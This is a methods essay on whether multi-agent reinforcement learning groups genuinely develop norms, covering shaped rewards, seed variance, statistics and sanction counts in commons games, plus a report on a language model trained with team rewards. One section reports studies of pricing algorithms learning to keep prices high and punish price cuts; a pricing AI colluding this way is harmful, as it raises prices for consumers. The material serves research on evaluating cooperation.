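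The second newcomer is especially informative because a group with a norm should be able to accommodate a stranger that complies, even if everything else about the stranger is new. If its arrival makes A and B strip their trees, their restraint depended on something other than the rule. If the residents zap it as often as they zap the first newcomer, they may just be punishing unfamiliar behaviour.

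The residents may stop sparing apples near the first newcomer out of self-interest, whether or not they have a norm, so researchers should look at trees the newcomer cannot reach. If the residents still spare the last apples there, the newcomer's violations have not ended their restraint in general.

A replacement can also fail for ordinary reasons. The newcomer may be bad at harvesting, so it should first show that it can keep a tree alive when alone. The residents may depend on having somebody in E's usual place, which researchers can check by putting a copy of another resident there. Finally, the residents may not have seen anyone take a last apple for millions of steps, and their networks may have lost their earlier response to it. Failure to zap the first newcomer is therefore only weak evidence that they never had a norm. If they zap the first newcomer but not the second, they are distinguishing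 an offence from unfamiliarity, which a habit of fitting in with E would not explain. Researchers could also let the newcomer keep learning, to see whether it learns the rule from being zapped.

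## Could shaped rewards explain the cooperation?

Researchers can give every orchard agent its own network, varied partners and a map with a real dilemma, and still add part of the other agents' harvest to its reward. The agent may then leave the last apple on a tree because doing so earns it more reward than taking the apple. In that case, the group does well in the original game because its members were trained on a game with different rewards.

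### The common added terms

Most added terms combine or compare the agents' recent rewards. In a grid game, the reward at a single step says little about who is doing well, so Hughes and colleagues use a running total in which older rewards fade:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$, also between 0 and 1, makes old rewards fade faster. The agent then learns from $r_i + F_i$ instead of from $r_i$ alone. If $\bar e_{-i}$ is the average running total of the other $N-1$ agents, the three versions of $F_i$ that Mohamed and colleagues use are:

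- *Others' average reward:* $F_i = \alpha\,\bar e_{-i}$. The agent gains when the others do.
- *Social value orientation:* $F_i = \alpha(\cos\phi\; e_i + \sin\phi\; \bar e_{-i})$. At an angle $\phi$ of 0° only the agent's own reward counts, and at 45° both count equally.
- *Inequity aversion:* $F_i = -\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$. The agent loses reward for being behind others (weight $\alpha$) and for being ahead of them (weight $\beta$).

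Some added terms do not refer to rewards at all. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pay an agent $k$ for changing what others do:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big].$$

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s next actions given the action $k$ took. The second averages those probabilities over all the actions $k$ could have taken. $D_{KL}$ measures how different the two distributions are. Suppose B turns left with probability 0.9 if A moves and 0.1 if A stands still, and A does each half the time. B's average probability of turning left is then 0.5, and A receives an influence reward of about 0.37 whether it moves or stands still. If B ignores A, A receives no influence reward.

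### How the dilemma disappears

In the invented commons with five agents, picking an endangered apple gives an agent a reward of 1, and sparing it gives the group three apples to share. Each shaped reward in the table is the agent's own reward plus the others' average reward, with $\alpha = 1$ and no fading totals.

| | The other four spare | The other four pick |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward for sparing | 3 | 0.6 |
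| Own reward for picking | 3.4 | 1 |
| Own reward plus others' average, for sparing | 6 | 2.2 |
| Own reward plus others' average, for picking | 5.8 | 2 |

An agent that spares its apple loses 0.4 and gives each of the others 0.6. It should always pick to maximize its own reward, but if the weight $\alpha$ is above 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, it should always spare to maximize the combined reward. If a spared apple yields $g$ apples shared among $n$ agents, the weight has to exceed $n/g - 1$, so ten agents sharing three apples would need a weight above 7/3.

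Such an agent needs no classification to spare the last apple. It does so even if nobody has ever objected to picking it and all its neighbours are stripping their trees. It also has a reason not to enforce anything, because a fine lowers the others' average reward and therefore its own training reward.

Inequity aversion can look much more like norm-following. If the other four spare their apples, an agent that picks gets 3.4 and each of the others gets 2.4. It is 1 ahead of everyone and loses $\beta$, so sparing is better if $\beta$ is above 0.4. If the other four pick, an agent that picks is level with them and loses nothing, so it picks. With $\beta = 0.6$ and no aversion to being behind, the agent spares its apple if at least three of the other four do, and otherwise picks it. Bicchieri's account expects the same dependence on others' conduct from somebody following a norm, but this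 agent only compares incomes.

A group is also perfectly equal if nobody eats. When Mohamed and colleagues strongly penalized agents in Clean Up for being ahead, the agents stopped eating.

Some shaped rewards only help agents find good behaviour sooner, without changing which behaviour is best. Hughes and colleagues think inequity aversion also helps agents find good behaviour sooner. An agent that strips a tree normally suffers the consequences much later, whereas a penalty for being ahead arrives at once. But as Mohamed and colleagues point out, social preferences are meant to change which behaviour is best. A high return from agents trained with such preferences is evidence that the change worked.

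### Paying agents to cooperate or to punish

Hughes and colleagues describe aversion to being ahead as a simple model of guilt, and aversion to being behind as a simple model of envy. Guilt directly makes an agent cooperate. It improved cooperation most in Clean Up, provided enough of the group had it. Envy did not improve cooperation there, but in the orchard game it raised the return much more than guilt did, even when only one agent in five was envious.

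Envy gives agents an incentive to use the beam. Suppose agent A's running total is 10 below B's and level with those of the other three. With the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their best results ($\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 0.05$), A loses $5/4 \times 10 = 12.5$ at that step. If A fines B, A loses 1 and B loses 50. A then loses another 3.75 for being 1 behind each of the other three, and about 0.5 for being 39 ahead of B. Fining B therefore immediately reduces A's total loss from 12.5 to about 5.2.

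This builds enforcement into the training reward, but the enforcement depends on how much an agent earns rather than how it behaves. A would fine B just as readily if B had earned more by picking from full trees, which harms nobody. A's sanctions therefore fail the third condition for norm-following, even if most of the agents it fines happen to be overharvesting.

The other four agents, though ordinary selfish learners, might still learn to avoid stripping trees if doing so usually leads to a fine. Their restraint would then depend on one agent's envy, and they might never fine anyone themselves. Researchers could check this by removing the envious agent and continuing to train the others. If nobody else punishes overharvesting and the trees soon go bare, the group was relying on a single enforcer rather than a shared classification.

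The berry experiment of Köster and colleagues and the altar game build enforcement in more directly, because they reward agents for zapping offenders.

Influence rewards are for affecting what other agents do, not for cooperation or punishment as such. Jaques and colleagues compared agents that got this reward with agents that could see the same information about others' actions but got no extra reward. The agents with the influence reward eventually earned a significantly higher collective return in Clean Up and in the orchard game, so the extra reward mattered and not just the information. In one Clean Up recording, an agent with the influence reward moved only when going for an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own view.

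That signal is useful, but it is neither restraint nor enforcement. Jaques and colleagues nevertheless infer from the structure of the games that agents with a higher collective return learned to cooperate more effectively. They also warn that an agent might influence others in a non-cooperative way. Driving neighbours away with a beam would presumably count as such influence.

### Three games and one revealing control

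Methods of this kind usually let each agent read the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues asked whether agents could manage without that access. Each of their agents learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies that model to what the others see and do to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

The researchers trained independent learners on Escape Room and Clean Up in groups of five, and on Commons Harvest in groups of seven. They tuned each method on a few seeds, fixed its settings, and then trained it from scratch on eight new seeds.

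Besides collective return, they report the return of the poorest agent and a measure called Nash welfare. If $\bar R_i$ is agent $i$'s average return, counting negative returns as zero, Nash welfare in Clean Up and Commons Harvest is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+\bar R_i)\right) - 1.$$

Nash welfare is 60 when five agents have 60 apples each, and about 2 when one of them has all 300. The table gives averages over the eight seeds. Returns include beam fines but not the added terms.

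| Game | What the agents learned from | Collective return | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Clean Up | Others' average, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Clean Up | Others' average, estimated | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Clean Up | Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
| Clean Up | Inequity aversion, estimated | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |
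| Commons Harvest | Own reward only | 211 | 27.9 | 30.1 |
| Commons Harvest | Own reward, rescaled | 302 | 31.2 | 42.0 |
| Commons Harvest | Others' average, true rewards | 657 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Commons Harvest | Others' average, estimated | 416 | 8.5 | 35.9 |
| Commons Harvest | Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
| Commons Harvest | Inequity aversion, estimated | 271 | 0.3 | 15.2 |

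For others' average reward, the estimating agents used their estimates to change how strongly each action was reinforced, without changing the reward itself. For inequity aversion, they included the estimates in the reward, along with a forecast of what each agent was about to earn. The forecast keeps an agent from treating a cleaner as poor just before the apples grow.

In Clean Up, the agents that earned 1,530 split into eaters and cleaners. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest got no apples. The added term is a simpler explanation for this split than roles assigned by the group. An agent trained on the others' average reward can gain by cleaning even if it never eats, because its training reward rises with every apple the others pick.

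In Commons Harvest, the same kind of agent raised the collective return from 211 to 657, but about 560 of those points went to one agent. The others restrained themselves, but the result resembles a monopoly more than a shared rule about trees. Inequity aversion with true rewards was worse, because agents fired at one another. Its average of −1,935 has a 95% interval of plus or minus 4,576, so it is weak evidence about a typical run.

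The rescaled reward matters most for the inference to norms. It is social value orientation with the angle set to 0°, so each agent gets extra reward based only on its own recent rewards. Of all the methods in this game, it produced the highest Nash welfare and left the poorest agent best off. Its agents also ate apples later, on average at step 108 instead of step 46, which is usually a sign of restraint. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that high welfare in this game is not evidence of concern for others, and it is not evidence of a norm either.

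The control also suggests that rescaling the rewards explains part of the other gains. Agents that estimated the others' rewards earned 205 points more than ordinary selfish learners, but the control agents, which had rescaled rewards and no concern for others, earned 91 points more. The 95% intervals for the two groups' returns overlap slightly (330 to 502 and 238 to 366, respectively). The social term probably helped, but a comparison with ordinary selfish learners alone would have made its benefit look almost twice as large. The experiments do not show why rescaling helped.

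In Escape Room, the same agents in each successful group worked the lever in every episode, until Mohamed and colleagues discounted the gains of any agent that had been ahead in earlier episodes. The agents then shared the lever work evenly, though the group lost about a quarter of the best possible return. The even split came from the discount rather than from a rota, since exactly three of the five agents pulled the lever at the first step in 18% of episodes, as often as if each had chosen independently.

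### A language model trained on collective rewards

The company General Reasoning applied the same idea to a language model. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a team in which one agent, called the CEO, receives a task and can hire up to eight specialists, who talk through a message board. All of them run on the same weights. During training, the members' rewards are added up, and everything any member wrote gets credit according to how the team's total compares with other attempts at the same task. Together, the shared policy and group score remove the incentive to free-ride.

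The training tasks were mostly practical, such as writing software or analysing markets. Zarov and colleagues then tested saved versions of the model in cooperation games that it had not trained on. In a public goods game, each agent chooses how much of an endowment to contribute to the group. The results depended heavily on whether agents could punish each other:

| Training step | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
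|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 94–97% |
| 100 | 81% | 94–97% |
| 150 | 31% | 94–97% |
| 200 | 51% | 94–97% |

Without punishment, every version of the model contributed generously at first. From training step 150 on, however, contributions collapsed during the game, and nobody contributed in the last round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. With punishment, contributions stayed high and did not change over training.

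Training on a shared reward therefore did not produce a general habit of contributing, though a researcher who had tested only the version from step 100 could easily have concluded that it did. Progress in training cannot explain the high contributions with punishment either, since they were just as high at step 50. The agents may have been following a norm of contributing, or they may have been contributing to avoid losing tokens. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know whom the agents punished and whether they would punish different targets if the group approved of something else.

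Coordination also got worse. In a stag hunt, each of eight agents can take a guaranteed 4 tokens or join a hunt that pays more but fails unless six take part. The share joining the hunt fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff but did not become more selfish. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation held up where it was enforced or paid off within the game, and declined where it depended on trust.

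Two other games involved an explicit rule. In a shared fishery with a stated sustainable quota, agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the quota, the fish never ran out, and nobody used the power to report others. The agents were given the rule, so their compliance does not show that they developed one. In the other game, a crew would run out of air unless two members left, and some crews drew lots. Of the agents drawn, 61% complied at step 50, and compliance peaked at 77% at step 170. At step 200, two of thirty crews drew lots but did not act on them, and everyone still aboard ran out of air. These lotteries are closer to a norm the group made itself, though a drawn agent might also have left to save the others.

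### Controls for shaped rewards

A paper should report the game's own reward separately from anything added to it. In the invented commons, five agents that all spare their apples earn 15 together. If each also receives the average of the others' rewards, their training rewards total 30. Inequity aversion can only subtract from the training rewards. Reporting the game's own reward lets readers compare groups, but it does not show why the agents cooperated.

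To test whether shaped rewards explain the cooperation, researchers can remove the added reward term after training and let the agents keep learning from the game's reward alone. The further learning is necessary because a trained policy does not use its reward to choose actions, so removing the term has no effect by itself. In the commons, sparing an apple now reduces an agent's reward by 0.4, so agents that cooperated only because of the added term should gradually start picking. If the group enforces a rule, an agent that starts picking should lose more in fines than it gains.

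Agents like those of Hughes and colleagues can see everyone's running total, and researchers should leave that input in place when they remove the shaped reward, or they will be testing two changes at once. An agent's estimate of its future reward will also be wrong at first, because it learned to predict the shaped reward, but researchers can retrain the estimate before they let the policy change. Even then, an agent may keep an unprofitable habit for a long time if it never tries anything else. Adding a newcomer trained only on the game's reward is a faster test, because the newcomer will look for ways to free-ride and researchers can see whether the others respond.

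The Avalon-M1 tests resemble a removal test because a model trained on shared rewards then played games with separate payoffs. But the game changed along with the reward, so a fall in contributions could mean that cooperation depended on the shared reward, or that the model never learned to cooperate in that kind of game.

A placebo helps separate the content of the added term from its side effects. Mohamed and colleagues' rescaled reward is a good start, but it still depends on how many apples the agent eats. A stricter placebo would give the agent the added rewards that an agent in a different group received at the same stage of training. These rewards would have realistic sizes and timing but would be unrelated to what the agent had just done, so on average they would not favour any action over another. If cooperation still improves, the benefit came from something like extra randomness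 in learning, and concern for others was not needed.

Researchers can also replace the other agents' rewards in the shaping term with rewards from a second group playing a separate copy of the game. Shuffling identities within one group would not affect terms based on others' average reward or inequity aversion, since both treat all the others alike. With the second group's rewards, an orchard agent would gain whenever the five agents in that group ate well, which it could not influence by sparing apples. If it stops cooperating, the link to its own group's harvest had made cooperation rewarding.

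One version of Clean Up already makes a partial change of this kind. Two of the five agents got 2 points per apple instead of 1, so agents that judged others by their own rewards misjudged them. Collective return was still similar to that of agents that saw the true values, so the added term does not need to be accurate for groups to do well. This version did not test what would happen if the term referred to the wrong group altogether.

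### An internal motive to comply

People who follow norms often feel bad when they break them. If guilt counts as a reward, an agent with an added penalty may have an internalised norm, and it would be unfair to dismiss its cooperation as the product of shaping. Hughes and colleagues present inequity aversion in this way, drawing on a large literature on how fairness norms help people resolve social dilemmas.

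The objection is right that a designed motive does not rule out a norm. What matters is whether the motive depends on the group's classification. Let $P$ be the set of actions that the group currently treats as punishable. An agent with a motive to comply could learn from

$$u_i = r_i - m \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i \in P],$$

which subtracts $m$ whenever it does something in $P$. If the group stops objecting to picking the last apple, that action leaves $P$ and the penalty disappears. If the group starts objecting to green apples, the agent gets a reason to avoid them. An inequity-averse agent has no such reason, because relabelling an action does not change anybody's income.

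This also limits what a removal test can show. Setting $m$ to 0 might destroy a real norm by taking away agents' motive to comply. A drop in cooperation would then show that the motive was necessary, but not that the group had no classification. To find out whether a classification guided the motive, researchers have to leave $m$ in place and change $P$.

The source of $P$ also matters. If a programmer permanently penalizes taking the last apple, agents will avoid taking it even after everyone else has stopped objecting. Their aversion is fixed and only happens to match a rule the group might have had. If agents instead learn $P$ from who gets zapped for what, the norm can come from the group, and the programmer has supplied only the motive to follow it. A paper on such agents could fairly claim that they learned which actions to avoid, but not that they learned to care about avoiding them.

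## Could a lucky or unfinished training run explain the cooperation?

Suppose a researcher trains the five orchard agents ten times, changing only the random seed. Two groups learn to spare the last apples, and the other eight strip the trees. If the researcher studies one of the two successful groups and reports that agents learn restraint in this game, the report will be wrong about most groups. A group can also look restrained because training stopped before its agents learned what they could gain by taking more.

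### Why runs of one setup diverge

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) lists sources of randomness in training: chance events in the task, the actions an agent tries while learning, the random starting values of its network, and small irregularities in hardware and software. In a group, the agents' responses to one another can magnify these differences. Early in one run, B might zap A several times just after A has taken a tree's last apple, so A learns to take fewer last apples and more trees survive. In another run, the same zaps might hit A while it is walking, and A learns nothing about apples. Later, one group may be sparing trees and the other stripping them, although the game and the learning method were the same.

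The average return over such runs may be far from the return of any single run. If two groups earn 1,000 each and eight earn 200 each, the average is 360.

Some of the results that Mohamed and colleagues report look like averages over a mix of successful and failed training runs. In Escape Room, where the best possible return is 17, one type of agent averaged 4.7 over eight runs with different seeds, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 8.2. Three runs at 17 and five at about −2.7 would give the same average and an interval of plus or minus 8.5, so most of the runs may have failed while a few reached perfect play.

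In Commons Harvest, agents that added an estimate of the others' average reward to their own averaged −1,604, plus or minus 4,721. A single bad run could explain this result. If seven groups earned about 390 each and one lost about 15,600, the mean and the interval would both match the reported figures. Each fine takes away 51 points, so a little over 300 fines in an episode would produce that loss. If this reading is right, a typical group earned much more than ordinary selfish learners, who averaged 211.

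### How many successful runs are enough?

If each run has a 20% chance of ending in cooperation, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89.$$

A researcher who trains ten groups and analyses the best one will usually have a cooperative group to show, even though four groups in five fail to cooperate.

An unbroken series of successes is better evidence, but short series prove little. If a fraction $f$ of runs fail, the probability that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ successes, as a one-sided 95% bound:

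$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a comparable figure. When all 50 of its seeds succeed, the two-sided interval for the chance that a new seed succeeds is 92.9% to 100%.

These calculations require independent runs. Five agents that trained together count as one run, because they adapted to one another. A thousand test episodes with the same group measure precisely how that group plays, but not how often training produces such a group.

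### Choosing settings on some seeds and testing on others

Luck can also affect which settings researchers choose, such as the learning rate or the weight of a social term. Suppose they try 40 settings on three seeds each, and every setting leads to cooperation in 20% of runs. A given setting has a 0.8% chance of succeeding on all three seeds, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does so is about 27%. That setting would look reliable, but on eight new seeds it would succeed fewer than two times on average.

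Mohamed and colleagues guarded against a lucky run by using eight new seeds. They scored each setting by its mean result minus the standard deviation across the tuning seeds (three in the main experiments), and they kept the chosen setting even when another did better in the new runs.

The score favours settings that work on every seed. For example, returns of 900, 100 and 50 have a mean of 350 and a standard deviation of 477, for a score of −127. Returns of 300, 280 and 320 have a lower mean, 300, but a standard deviation of only 20, for a score of 280.

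Mohamed and colleagues call the score a rule of thumb, and using it sometimes led to poor settings. In Escape Room, it led to a weak social term that had been sufficient on the three tuning seeds but reached only about half the best return on the new ones. In another experiment, which used two tuning seeds, it led to a setting for ordinary learners with memory that then earned three apples in Clean Up. Readers can see these failures because the reported figures come from new seeds.

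A good average on new seeds shows that a method tends to work, but a claim about norms also needs a count of the groups that behaved as described. Mohamed and colleagues report this count for agents that discounted the gains of whoever had been ahead. None of the eight groups shared the lever work without the discount, while six or all eight did with it, depending on the method and group size. With six successes out of eight, a failure rate as high as 60% is still plausible by the same kind of bound.

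### Intervals and robust averages

Current statistical advice for reinforcement learning mostly concerns average scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends reporting a bootstrap interval instead of a single number. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed runs, with repeats, and measures how much the average varies across them. This method cannot reveal outcomes that did not occur in the observed runs. If only three groups were trained and all three happened to cooperate, every new sample will contain only cooperative groups.

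*Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals based on few seeds often miss the true value, and concluded that trustworthy intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of fast single-agent benchmarks, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty, because the first three runs happened to agree. On the hardest tasks the interval was still about 30% with twenty seeds, since the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

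A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule out a split between high and low returns either. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while a confidence interval describes uncertainty about their mean. If half of a thousand Escape Room groups earned 17 and the other half earned 0, the confidence interval would be narrow and centered on 8.5, a return that no group earned.

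Another common remedy is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it with nine seeds, so it drops the two best and the two worst and averages the other five. This describes a typical run well, but if two orchard groups out of nine cooperate, or two collapse into constant zapping, the interquartile mean excludes them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises also reporting worst-case results when safety matters. With eight or twenty groups, a paper can simply plot each group's result.

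### High profits in simulated markets

More seeds do not help if all the runs stop too early. Economists have studied this problem closely in simulated markets, where high profits can look like an agreement between sellers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two algorithms repeatedly set prices against each other. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that competition in a single round of the baseline market would lead to a price of 1.473, while sellers maximising their joint profit would charge 1.925.

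The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After charging price $p$ in situation $s$ and earning a profit $\pi$, a seller updates one entry:

$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big].$$

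The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves, $\delta$ is the discount factor, and $s'$ is the next situation. A seller usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes explores by charging a random one, less often as training continues. Depending on the settings, the sellers ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs from earlier show how unfinished learning can produce such profits. Two sellers get 3 each if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one, and a seller that undercuts alone gets 5. For simplicity, let them have no memory and no interest in later rounds, so that neither can punish the other, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Suppose that so far each has tried the low price only when the other did too. Each then values the low price at 1 and the high price at 3, and both charge the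 high price. After $n$ attempts at undercutting a high price, a seller values the low price at

$$5 - 4 \times 0.9^n,$$

which first exceeds 3 at the seventh attempt. If exploration ends after six attempts or fewer, both sellers keep the high price for good, although either could earn more by undercutting.

Calvano and colleagues warned that high prices do not prove collusion. In an earlier study they discuss, sellers without memory could not have punished defection, yet they restricted their output even more than sellers with memory did. Calvano and colleagues therefore also tested how trained sellers responded to a price cut. In each of 1,000 separately trained pairs, they forced one seller to lower its price for a single round and let the other respond as it had learned to.

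The rival cut its own price in the next round. In pairs that had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival's price fell by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Sellers that had no memory, or that gave future profits little weight, earned only modest extra profits. These comparisons suggest that the high prices depended on the possibility of punishment.

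### The dispute over exploration and punishment

Critics accept the price pattern but question whether it shows collusion. In a simplified market with only two prices, den Boer and colleagues found that collusive strategies did not sustain a substantial share of the high-price outcomes. They also showed that strategies with no reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the same pattern after a forced price cut. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, report that price wars also follow when a seller raises its price. They add that algorithms can settle on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and penalise departures from those outcomes too. A seller that responds the same way to price rises and price cuts may be responding to any departure from routine.

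*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) also reports that algorithms can learn schemes in which a seller that deviates later punishes itself, whatever its rival does. Low prices after a forced cut therefore do not show that the rival caused the loss, and researchers have to look at each seller's response separately.

Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated battery operators and found that high profits and seemingly collusive decisions could come from imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) give further evidence for this in *Collusion by mistake* and argue that more sophisticated algorithms might compete harder. How an algorithm updates its estimates also matters. Den Boer and colleagues report that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found prices became competitive when sellers also learned from what other prices would have earned. This fits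 the small example above, because a seller given the profit that undercutting would have earned would not need seven attempts to learn it.

Researchers still disagreed about this in 2025 and 2026. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) attributes high prices to incomplete learning, because its sellers never learn what undercutting is worth. The overview *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a finding that Q-learning shows no collusion when it explores enough. By contrast, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) again finds that Q-learning sellers learn to punish price deviations. In the latest version of *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) lets players choose how much their algorithms explore. In every equilibrium, the players earn more than they would by competing in a single round, and in his simulations they tend to choose more exploration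 than is best for their joint payoff. This is evidence against treating all high profits as an accident of too little exploration.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Conjeaud calls an equilibrium collusive if it pays both players more than the one-round equilibrium. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) likewise uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, whereas Calvano and colleagues require a scheme of reward and punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) challenges the link between high prices and threats. If an author uses "norm" for any cooperative outcome in a grid game, the inference from high return to norms is true by definition, but the word then doesn't imply a shared classification or sanctions.

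### Checks for unfinished learning

In the orchard, unfinished learning is more likely to show up as poor harvesting, because an agent that takes a last apple is rewarded immediately. If Perolat and colleagues had stopped training in the first phase, when the agents were still clumsy, they would have seen plentiful apples and a high return.

The obvious check is to train for longer. When Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training of agents with memory and a limited view in Commons Harvest, most of their own methods barely changed after the original stopping point, but one setting collapsed into beam fights. However, a flat learning curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents that hardly explore or hardly learn will stop changing whether or not they have found the best behaviour. In the pricing experiments, strategies settled only once exploration had nearly ended, and Mohamed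 and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate during training, as is common. Researchers should therefore raise exploration and the learning rate again for a while and check whether the agents still show restraint.

Researchers can also test directly whether an agent is missing an opportunity. Calvano and colleagues calculated the best response to each trained rival. In their main setting, both sellers were playing their best response in about half the pairs, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. An exact calculation is impractical in the orchard, but researchers can again keep the other agents fixed and train a new one among them. If the new agent learns to take last apples, earns more than the agent it replaced and rarely gets zapped, the original agent had not finished learning.

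To run the orchard equivalent of the forced price cut, researchers can make one trained agent take a tree's last apple and watch how the others respond. Given Epivent and Lambin's finding, they should compare that response with the response to a harmless surprise, such as the agent walking backwards past a full tree.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites evidence that collusive outcomes break down when algorithms meet opponents they didn't train with. As with orchard groups, either private habits or conflicting conventions could cause this breakdown.

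### When differences between runs support a norm

Runs can differ for reasons other than luck. Suppose ten groups play Allelopathic Harvest with the same payoffs, map and learning method. Five learn to avoid red and zap players that plant it, while the other five do the same with green. What the runs share cannot by itself explain why red is punishable in one group and permitted in another. The difference must come from what happened within each run, as one would expect if each group had developed its own classification. For example, the classifier agents of Vinitsky and colleagues settled on different berries in different runs.

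The match between the colour a group avoids and the colour it punishes matters more than the variety of colours across groups. Groups could come to plant different colours without any rule, just because a field of any single colour ripens quickly. But if zapping were unrelated to what a group avoids, each group would have an even chance of zapping mainly the colour it avoids, and the probability of all ten doing so would be only about 1 in 1,000.

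| Explanation | What groups avoid | What groups zap |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs with one best solution | The same thing in every run | No particular relation to what they avoid |
| Luck or unfinished learning | Different things, or nothing | No particular relation to what they avoid |
| A norm that developed within each run | Possibly different things | What that group avoids |

The pricing experiments come close to the last row. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only a little over a quarter of the pairs, and that price differed from pair to pair. In pairs that had settled on 1.74, sellers did not react to a rival charging 1.74. In pairs that had settled on 1.89, when one seller was forced to cut its price to 1.74, the rival lowered its own by about 17%. A price that was normal in one pair therefore triggered a price war in another. Calvano and colleagues conclude that how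 two algorithms coordinate depends on their particular history.

This is still weaker than evidence of a norm. With only two sellers, the one that responds is always the one that lost sales, so reciprocity is enough to explain the response. The price wars after price rises also suggest that sellers may respond to anything unfamiliar. A group that plants only green could likewise zap red planters because red is unfamiliar, so even if agents punish the same behavior they avoid, the harmless-surprise test is still needed.

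To use this evidence, researchers have to analyse each run before averaging. If half the groups never plant red and half never plant green, the average group plants each colour half the time and appears to have no rule. Similarly, when Calvano and colleagues averaged their sellers' strategies across all pairs, the averaged strategy was almost flat and fairly competitive, although nearly every pair had settled on high prices and defended them. Uniform results are not evidence against a norm, however, because groups may all adopt the same rule if it is clearly the most useful one, as a rule against taking the last apple might be.

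## Which measurements show compliance with a shared classification?

Most of the controls so far need extra training or a staged test. A log of ordinary play requires neither and still provides useful evidence, because it records who took a last apple, who could have taken one but did not, and who was zapped afterwards. Two groups with the same collective return can differ greatly in these records.

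### Counting opportunities and sanctions

Researchers have to start from a candidate rule, which here forbids taking a tree's last apple. An agent has an opportunity to break the rule whenever it comes within one step of a last apple. It violates the rule if it eats the apple and complies if it walks away. A zap counts as a response if it hits the agent within the next 20 steps. A bystander is an agent that has not fed at that tree recently and so lost nothing when the apple was eaten.

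The counts below are invented and cover 100 episodes for each of two groups of five agents. For simplicity, at most one zap follows each opportunity.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return per episode | 600 | 600 |
| Opportunities, $O$ | 1,000 | 200 |
| Violations, $V$ | 50 | 50 |
| All zaps, $Z$ | 80 | 80 |
| Zaps after a violation, $Z_V$ | 40 | 10 |
| Zaps after compliance, $Z_C$ | 19 | 30 |
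| Zaps after a violation, by bystanders, $Z_B$ | 26 | 1 |

The groups have the same return and the same number of violations and zaps. The remaining zaps, 21 in Group 1 and 40 in Group 2, hit agents with no recent opportunity. Five measures can be calculated from these counts, and the sixth requires a little more information.

| Measure | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per opportunity | $V/O$ | 5% | 25% |
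| Share of zaps that hit violators | $Z_V/Z$ | 50% | 12.5% |
| Share of violations that led to a zap | $Z_V/V$ | 80% | 20% |
| Log ratio of being zapped after violating versus complying | $\ln\dfrac{Z_V/V}{Z_C/(O-V)}$ | 3.7 | 0 |
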